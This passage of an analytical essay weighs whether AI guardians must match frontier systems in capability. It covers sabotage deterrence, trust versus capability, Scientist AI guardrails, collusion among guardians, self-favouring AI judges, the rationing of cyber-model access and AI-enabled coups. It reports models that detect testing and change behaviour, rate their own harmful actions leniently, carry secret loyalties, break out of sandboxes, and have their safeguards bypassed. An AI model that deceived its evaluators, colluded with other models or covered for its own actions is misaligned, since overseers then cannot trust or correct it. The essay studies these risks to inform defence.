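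A second dispute is whether sabotage can stop a project or only delay it. MIRI notes that developers can return to a saved version of a damaged model, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games on AI, the two sides often sabotaged each other and both kept going. If each attack destroys three months of work, an attack every six months only halves a project's speed. To stop the project altogether, the saboteur would have to succeed every three months, even as the developers learn from each attack.

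According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the related objection that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can still steer a rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. They add that a rival that pressed on would reveal its intentions, and others could then escalate. MIRI warns that threatening targets beyond the AI project would be far more dangerous than threatening only to disable it, because the conflict would be much more likely to escalate out of control.

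In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that retaliation would be as reliable as in nuclear deterrence, or that victims could tell who had attacked them. These objections are weaker, because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, which sabotage can do even if nobody knows who was responsible.

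The arrangement also works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so heavily. But developers have good reasons to want strong protection, because many measures that keep out foreign saboteurs also keep out thieves and help contain the developer's own agents.

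Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on a more stable system of verification. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to see and attack than a change in how a company does its research, but stopping there would delay many of AI's benefits.

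## Is a trustworthy guardian better than a more capable one?

A guardian AI can miss an attack, but it can also be faulty, deceptive or under an attacker's control. The parity claim concerns only missed attacks. If the most capable guardian is also the hardest to trust, an owner may do better with a weaker one, even though it misses more attacks.

### Why trust can fall as capability rises

An engineer can read every rule in a simple fraud filter, but nobody can do that with the billions of parameters in a large language model, so owners of large models rely mostly on tests. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some models can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. In experiments where weaker models oversee stronger ones, oversight generally becomes less reliable as the gap in capability grows.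 OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

A more capable guardian is also more useful to an attacker who takes it over. Control of a small model that recognises suspicious payments lets the attacker get fraudulent payments through, whereas control of a model that searches a bank's software for flaws gives the attacker a list of flaws to exploit.

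However, trust depends on a model's safeguards as well as its capability. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but its safeguards were much easier to defeat than Anthropic's. A strong model from a careful developer may therefore be harder to corrupt than a weak one from a careless developer. A proof checker or a small classifier is too simple to plan a deception, but it can do only a narrow job.

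### A simple model of the trade-off

Let t be the chance that a guardian is trustworthy, d the share of attacks it catches if trustworthy, and h the harm it adds if corrupt. If attacks would do one unit of harm in total without a guardian, the guardian's expected value is t·d − (1 − t)·h.

Suppose a weak guardian has a 95% chance of being trustworthy and catches 60% of attacks, while a strong one has a 70% chance and catches 90%. The weak one is worth 0.57 − 0.05h and the strong one 0.63 − 0.3h, so the strong one is better only if h is below 0.24:

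| Harm a corrupt guardian adds (h) | Value of the weak guardian | Value of the strong guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.27 |

Above h = 2.1, the strong guardian is worse than no guardian at all. The weak one is worth having until h reaches 11.4.

The size of h depends largely on how much authority the owner gives the guardian. A corrupt filter that can only pass or refuse messages adds little harm by letting attacks through, because they would have got through without it. A corrupt guardian with administrator rights over a hospital's network could do more damage than all outside attackers together. An owner might therefore use a frontier model to search source code for flaws, but give control of the live network to a simpler system.

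The result is very sensitive to t, which nobody knows how to measure. If the strong guardian had a 90% chance of being trustworthy instead of 70%, it would be the better choice until h reached 4.8, twenty times the original limit. The model also gives both guardians the same h. A more capable guardian could probably do more harm if corrupt, and giving it a higher h would favour the weak guardian.

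The model also treats d as fixed, although a weak guardian may catch far fewer attacks by frontier systems. If the weak guardian caught only 20%, the strong one would be better until h reached about 1.8. The model leaves out false alarms and averages over outcomes, but an owner who could not survive a corrupt guardian might prefer a 5% risk of one to a 30% risk, regardless of the averages.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

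Owners would not face this trade-off if a guardian became more trustworthy as it became more capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system intended to work that way.

Today's leading models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for their answers or actions. Bengio and colleagues argue that both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended. Their proposed Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely statements are to be true. If its training data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would treat this as evidence that somebody wrote the sentence, and the truth of the claim would be only one possible explanation. One component would propose explanations for the data, and another would combine them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would be non-agentic,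 meaning it would have no goals of its own, and it would keep no memory between questions.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that each action proposed by an AI agent violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that chance was too high. For example, suppose a hospital's rule against harming patients has three plausible interpretations, and an action has a 1%, 2% and 6% chance of violating them. The chance of violating at least one is at least 6%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would block the action even though it is probably harmless under every interpretation.

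Bengio and colleagues still require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the agent can't easily get around it. They give little argument for why it must be fully as capable, and debate and proof checking suggest that some work takes much less capability to check than to do. But a weaker guardrail may have more trouble predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar action.

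Ball and colleagues pointed out that if a trustworthy system this capable existed, people might not need the untrusted agent. Bengio's answer, in a 2025 paper, is that others may build agents despite the risks. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he was also working on a way to turn the honest predictor into an agent with the same safety guarantees. If that works, developers who adopt it will have less need for a separate guardrail but will still need protection from everyone else's agents.

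### What the safety proof covers

Bengio's 2026 paper argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among all possible predictors, and training would not directly favour them because it would never reward a predictor for what happens after people act on its answers.

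Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to underestimate danger on 20 questions, and it has a 10% chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10^−20. But if one hidden cause produces all 20 errors, the chance could be as high as 10%. The safety case therefore depends on whether training can link such errors by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the risk under assumptions about how training behaves, but those assumptions still need testing on real systems.

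The proof concerns t more than d. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a predictor could meet its conditions and still miss attacks. It also measures danger by what the training data support rather than by what is true, so an honest predictor may rate a new kind of attack as safe if the data contain no sign of it. The paper sets requirements for separating facts from people's claims in the training data but does not supply a finished method for doing so.

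LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in its design. That would be a major advantage over current models, which Bengio's 2025 paper says tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. But LawZero says its proof rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", so people would still need to be able to trust whoever operates an honest guardian.

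### Can LawZero build it in time?

LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, while a Scientist AI at the frontier would cost billions. In September, Canada and Germany gave it CAN$300 million, or US$216 million according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will help pay for computing infrastructure in Canada and a larger research team. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

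LawZero would need far more than these sums to meet its own standard for guarding frontier agents. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as on paper, and who think it could arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that the stakes justify trying several approaches, and that his design can reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models.

LawZero also has a quicker plan, which is to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. This would be much cheaper than training a frontier model from scratch. But Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail would not be perfectly reliable, and warn that a model trained to imitate people could have picked up human-like goals. So the first version may have some of the faults that the full design is meant to remove.

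### Several guardians that cannot easily collude

Eric Drexler, who has written about AI governance at Oxford, does not want to rely on any single trustworthy system. In an online discussion, he argued that people can readily keep superintelligent "oracles" (AI systems that only answer questions) from colluding, without limiting the oracles' intelligence. He also recommends replacing a single opaque agent with "open agencies", in which AI systems play different roles under human guidance.

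Two untrustworthy systems can collude only if each expects the other to join in, both hide the same thing, and neither has more to gain from reporting the other. These conditions are harder to meet when the systems have different training, different information and no shared memory.

Suppose five strong guardians each have a 30% chance of being untrustworthy. If the chances are independent, all five are untrustworthy only 0.24% of the time, well below the 5% risk for the single weak guardian. But if they share training data or a developer, and there is a 10% chance that this corrupts all of them, the risk is at least 10%, no matter how many more guardians of the same kind are added.

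An honest guardian helps only if it spots the problem and the owner acts when it disagrees with the other guardians. If a single objection blocks an action, false alarms add up. If their mistakes are independent, five guardians that each wrongly object to 2% of harmless actions would together block almost 10% of them.

One objection, apparently written by a language model in the style of a critic called Nate, is that dividing AI into separate services achieves little, because either the services are too limited to do what matters or one of them is intelligent enough to bring back the whole problem of making AI safe. Drexler replied that this confuses his work on AI services with his argument about collusion, which does not assume limited intelligence. His reply answers the charge that his systems would be too weak, but leaves open whether systems much more intelligent than people could coordinate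 in ways nobody had thought to prevent.

In an *AI Prospects* post about AI safety without trusting AI, Drexler writes that ensuring safety will require advanced AI. If he is right, owners will need capable systems even if they don't have to trust any particular one.

### Do models go easy on their own kind?

A few developers make most frontier models, so an owner may end up using a model to check a copy of itself or a closely related model. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this sometimes makes the checker more lenient.

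The clearest problem arises when a model judges what it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions either in a new conversation or as a follow-up to their own work. All ten rated their own work more favourably in at least some of the tests. In one coding test, a working patch scored higher than a broken one about 99% of the time when the model rated it in a new conversation, but only 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of nine or ten out of ten in a new conversation, but zero when the leak appeared to be its own action. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

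Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so a copy that sees an action in a new conversation can avoid this particular bias. But Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test monitors on actions by other models or by people, which can make self-monitoring look more reliable than it is.

Other studies test whether models prefer their own answers when grading quality, with mixed results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed no clear bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. This greatly weakens the earlier evidence, but some bias remained.

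Some evidence also suggests that AI judges are lenient towards models from their own family. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most judges favoured answers from their own model or family more than human raters and six control judges did. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation, found this bias mainly in Google's judge, with little or none in Anthropic's and OpenAI's. *CAREBench* (2026) is the closest to a guardian's work because its judges decided whether answers met a child-safety standard. Across 7,489 decisions, they were modestly less likely to reject answers from their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave unacceptable answers.

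More capable judges may not be fairer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step also favoured their own work, and not necessarily less than other models did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own work more when they recognised it. If more capable models are also better at recognising their own work, this bias could grow with capability.

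None of these studies tested models that were deliberately trying to protect each other. Khullar and colleagues think such collusion would probably have different causes from the bias they measured, but a similar result. The studies still give owners a reason to choose a guardian from a different model family than the system it checks, especially when several suitable models are available.

Related models can also make the same mistakes without favouring each other, so a second guardian from the same family may add little protection. Comparing the two guardians' verdicts would not reveal mistakes they share, just as *M-GATE* could not detect a bias that all three of its judges shared.

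## Who gains power under each view?

If guardians have to match frontier systems, the few companies and governments that can build those systems would also decide who gets protection against them. An owner can choose a guardian from a different model family only if more than one developer is willing to supply one. If weaker guardians are good enough, many more organisations could protect themselves, although some cheap defences give power to others, such as the companies that sell chips or DNA.

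One organisation can own the model, another can operate the guardian, and a third can decide whom it protects. These roles fell differently in three cases from 2026:

| Case | Who owns the model | Who operates the guardian | Who decides whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing partners scan their own code | Anthropic | Each partner | Anthropic chooses the partners, and they choose what to scan |
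| Anthropic scans open-source software | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face analyses its logs with GLM-5.2 | Z.ai made it, but anyone can keep a copy | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

The parity claim is only about how capable the model must be. But the owner of a closed model can usually influence the other two roles as well, because the owner sets the terms for anyone else's use of it.

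### Who got the strongest cyber models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, about 50 organisations had access to it, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations but said they included government organisations.

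Anthropic had a serious reason to restrict access. It wrote on 22 May that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It chose partners whose software is so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. But it also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and its roughly 200 partners were at most one in 1,000 of those.

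The partners' fixes also protected everyone else who used their software. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that these fixes do little for less widely used software, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could use a model like Mythos to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. Schneier and Lie think the company was trying to act responsibly, but they object to a private firm deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first.

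European institutions also complained. The Next Web reports that the European Central Bank called euro-area banks together after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software many of them used. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its own new model. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing.

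India's government asked for access to Mythos Preview in April. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (Prakash, 2026) argued that the government should invest in open-source resources instead, because relying on a proprietary model for national security was an unacceptable risk. India's national cyber response team later got access and is using the model in small, controlled experiments, according to *CERT-In Gets Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Singh).

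OpenAI presented its own policy as more open. It told Nextgov/FCW that it disagreed with restricting advanced cyber capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners" (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 7 May 2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, defenders who pass OpenAI's checks get fewer refusals, and a smaller group that protects critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is mainly more permissive, not more capable. The policy reached more defenders than Glasswing did, but OpenAI still decided who qualified as a defender.

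On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, but only organisations can get the access needed for simulated attacks, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

That was 182 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. More than five weeks earlier, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic could therefore choose who had that skill for less than five months. But by October it had stronger models to ration, so a company that stays at the frontier can keep choosing whom to favour even though each model's advantage is temporary.

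### The US government overrules Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government sent a letter ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

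Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted this. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon and at least five other companies contacted officials. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously.

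Anthropic considered the problem minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write one demonstration exploit, and that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers while taking a useful tool from defenders. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government had overreacted.

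On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these partners. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still discussing its foreign partners with officials.

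The government's influence extended beyond Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz report that, at its request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

To do this, the government needed only legal authority over a company on its territory, not a frontier model of its own. The argument that requiring parity concentrates power assumes that whoever runs a frontier system controls it unless somebody can overrule them, and in June the government overruled the company. Power over the strongest guardians was still concentrated, but officials in Washington held part of it.

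The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that access to leading models can end "on a foreign government's whim, without recourse". The United States Studies Centre in Sydney sees no credible way for Australia to build frontier models itself. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026), some countries could seek protection by aligning with the United States or China, and might offer public data or energy in return for access. If the parity claim is true, most of the world may have to make such bargains.

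Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would leave the government's power in place but make it harder to use arbitrarily.

### Could a company overpower a state?

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that a leading company could end up stronger than its own government. She expects armies, auditors and software developers to need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The leading developers are now only months apart, so none of them is indispensable. But if AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a much larger gap in capability.

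Suppose a company is three months ahead. If capability doubles every four months, its AI is 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every two weeks, its AI is about 90 times as capable. Cotra thinks that with a lead that large, everyone might depend on the company's AI for protection against that same AI. The company could sell the police and army systems that are secretly loyal to its chief executive, or sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons.

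The scenario requires the parity claim to be true, progress to be very fast, and the government to act too late. In June, officials were able to force Anthropic to withdraw its best models within a day because the company depended on American law, staff and data centres. They might hesitate to do that to a company whose AI already ran the country's defences, since they would be switching off their own protection.

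Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Rivals and governments could then keep up, but so could criminals who got around the safeguards, and defenders would lose the kind of head start that Glasswing gave them. She also suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. That would restrain a chief executive more than a government that can rewrite the law. An outside body would have to verify that companies comply with both rules.

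### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use AI to seize a state. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or expose the plot. If a plot needs 200 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, it has about a 2% chance of staying secret. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 82%.

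Davidson and colleagues worry about several routes to a coup. A head of state could openly make the army's AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, and the model might pass that loyalty on to any successors it helps train. Or a small group could have sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

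Sole use of a superior system is much more dangerous if the parity claim is true, because nobody else could defend against it. The risk from guardians' loyalty doesn't depend on that claim. Thousands of ordinary guardians that control drones or government computers could support a coup if they all obeyed one person. A secret loyalty in a popular open-weight model could also spread to guardians run by unrelated organisations.

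Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share powerful systems among several independent institutions. A government could share systems this way without publishing a model. For example, it could give the legislature, the courts and the army separate access to equally capable systems, so that none of them relied on a guardian that another controlled.

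### Guardians in many hands

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defences that do not depend on a trusted protector. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack. He calls this "d/acc", usually short for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". His historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves.

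His examples include clean indoor air, software with proofs of security, and tools that help people judge what they read online. Many people can own an air filter or run a proof checker without needing a frontier company's permission or giving anyone else power over them. Where protection works this way, defensive accelerationism is a strong alternative to relying on whoever leads in AI.

Guardians built on open-weight models spread power less evenly, because attackers can download the same models. Suppose a new open-weight model lowers the yearly risk of a serious break-in from 10% to 5% for organisations that use it for defence, but raises it to 20% for those that do not. The average risk then falls only if more than two-thirds of organisations use the model for defence. A bank probably would and a village school probably would not, so publishing the model could lower the average risk while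 making the weakest organisations less safe.

Open-weight models also come from only a few places. Aspen Digital reports that in early July, six of the seven best were Chinese, and that the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on such models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that Europeans mostly download them through the American platforms GitHub and Hugging Face. No government can switch off a copy that a hospital already has, which makes it a safer fallback than Fable 5 was in June. But the hospital still depends on foreign companies for the next version, which it may need as attackers' models improve.

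### Cheap blocking can concentrate power

A company that screens DNA orders can have a great deal of power over biologists even if its software is modest. As long as some suppliers don't screen, a customer refused by one company can buy elsewhere. If every supplier had to use the same list of dangerous sequences and customers, whoever kept the list could shut a laboratory out of the whole market. That rule would concentrate power, but it would also make screening much better at stopping attackers.

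A cloud company can close a customer's account without having a better model than the customer's. Very few companies make the most advanced processors, and governments can tell them whom to supply. If blocking that doesn't require a frontier model turns out to be enough to guard against other AI, power may move from the companies with the best AI to the companies and states that control the chips and cloud services that AI runs on.

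In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposes a chokepoint of his own, designed to leave little room for favouritism. The large-scale chips used for AI would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The approvals would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use them to shut down a rival's machines while keeping their own on.

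That is an improvement on a switch that can target one company, as the American order did in June, but some danger remains. A state with secretly held chips that ignored the signal would gain a great deal from a shutdown, and the three bodies could extract concessions from everybody by threatening a shutdown.

### When blocking means watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity hasn't yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from easily available materials. Prohibiting those materials might not have been enough, because some people would want to cause mass destruction whatever the penalty.

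If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 people who would. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the authorities would have to keep the chance of missing each one to about 1 in 76,000 or less. Bostrom argues that reliable prevention would require intense surveillance everywhere and effective global governance, so that no country could opt out. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious activity and alerts human officers.

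The AI in this scenario only needs to recognise when someone is assembling a weapon, which a system well below the frontier could be able to do. Such a system could therefore support a more complete concentration of power than any company has now, similar to scenarios in which a single AI or government stays in charge of the world. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help a tyranny entrench itself, and he presents the surveillance as a possible consequence of his hypothesis, not as a policy to adopt today.

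His argument is weaker where defenders can make an attack fail without identifying the attacker. Cleaner air and stocks of respirators, for example, would reduce the harm from an engineered virus even if nobody had watched the person who made it. Each such defence reduces the need for surveillance, so people who care about liberty have good reason to fund it early. But nobody knows of an equivalent defence against every possible weapon.

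### Arrangements in between

A company can own a frontier model without fully controlling who is safe. One way is tiered access, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use and which lets many defenders operate a strong guardian. This access has widened considerably over time. Since November, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code-scanning product, even if they are outside the verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In December, Anthropic opened the model to vetted security teams in the American public sector on a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

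The provider can still refuse or remove a customer, and the government can overrule the provider. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data, so it may learn their weaknesses. Aspen Digital writes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to frontier models. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a period of notice would make their access more dependable, and a tested open-weight model on their own computers would limit the damage if they lost it.

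If a government runs the guardian, it decides whom to protect. It can put a rural hospital ahead of a profitable bank, and voters can punish it if it chooses badly. ENISA and India's response team are public bodies that run a private company's model, so they control what they scan but can lose access to the model. The American government announced another approach on 14 July with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates reports of software flaws and does not need to own or run the model that finds them. Aspen Digital notes that it is unclear which sectors Gold Eagle will put first, or how it will help those that can't afford to fix the flaws it reports.

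Public control also worries Davidson and colleagues, because a leader who commands every guardian may not need anyone's consent. The risk is smaller if the guardians answer to several institutions and can only do defensive work. A public service that sends patches to hospitals would be much less useful in a coup than one with administrator rights over the hospitals' computers.

Outside evaluators let people other than a model's developer learn what it can do. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. AISI, METR and the firm Frontier Design also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Evaluators like these could look for the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues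 fear, and check whether a company has kept a much stronger system to itself.

An evaluator cannot stop a developer through knowledge alone, and a firm that depends on the developer's money may be slow to report bad news. Testing models is also getting harder. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Evaluators would weaken the link between capability and control much more if they reported to a regulator that could halt a release, and if the developer could neither choose nor dismiss them.
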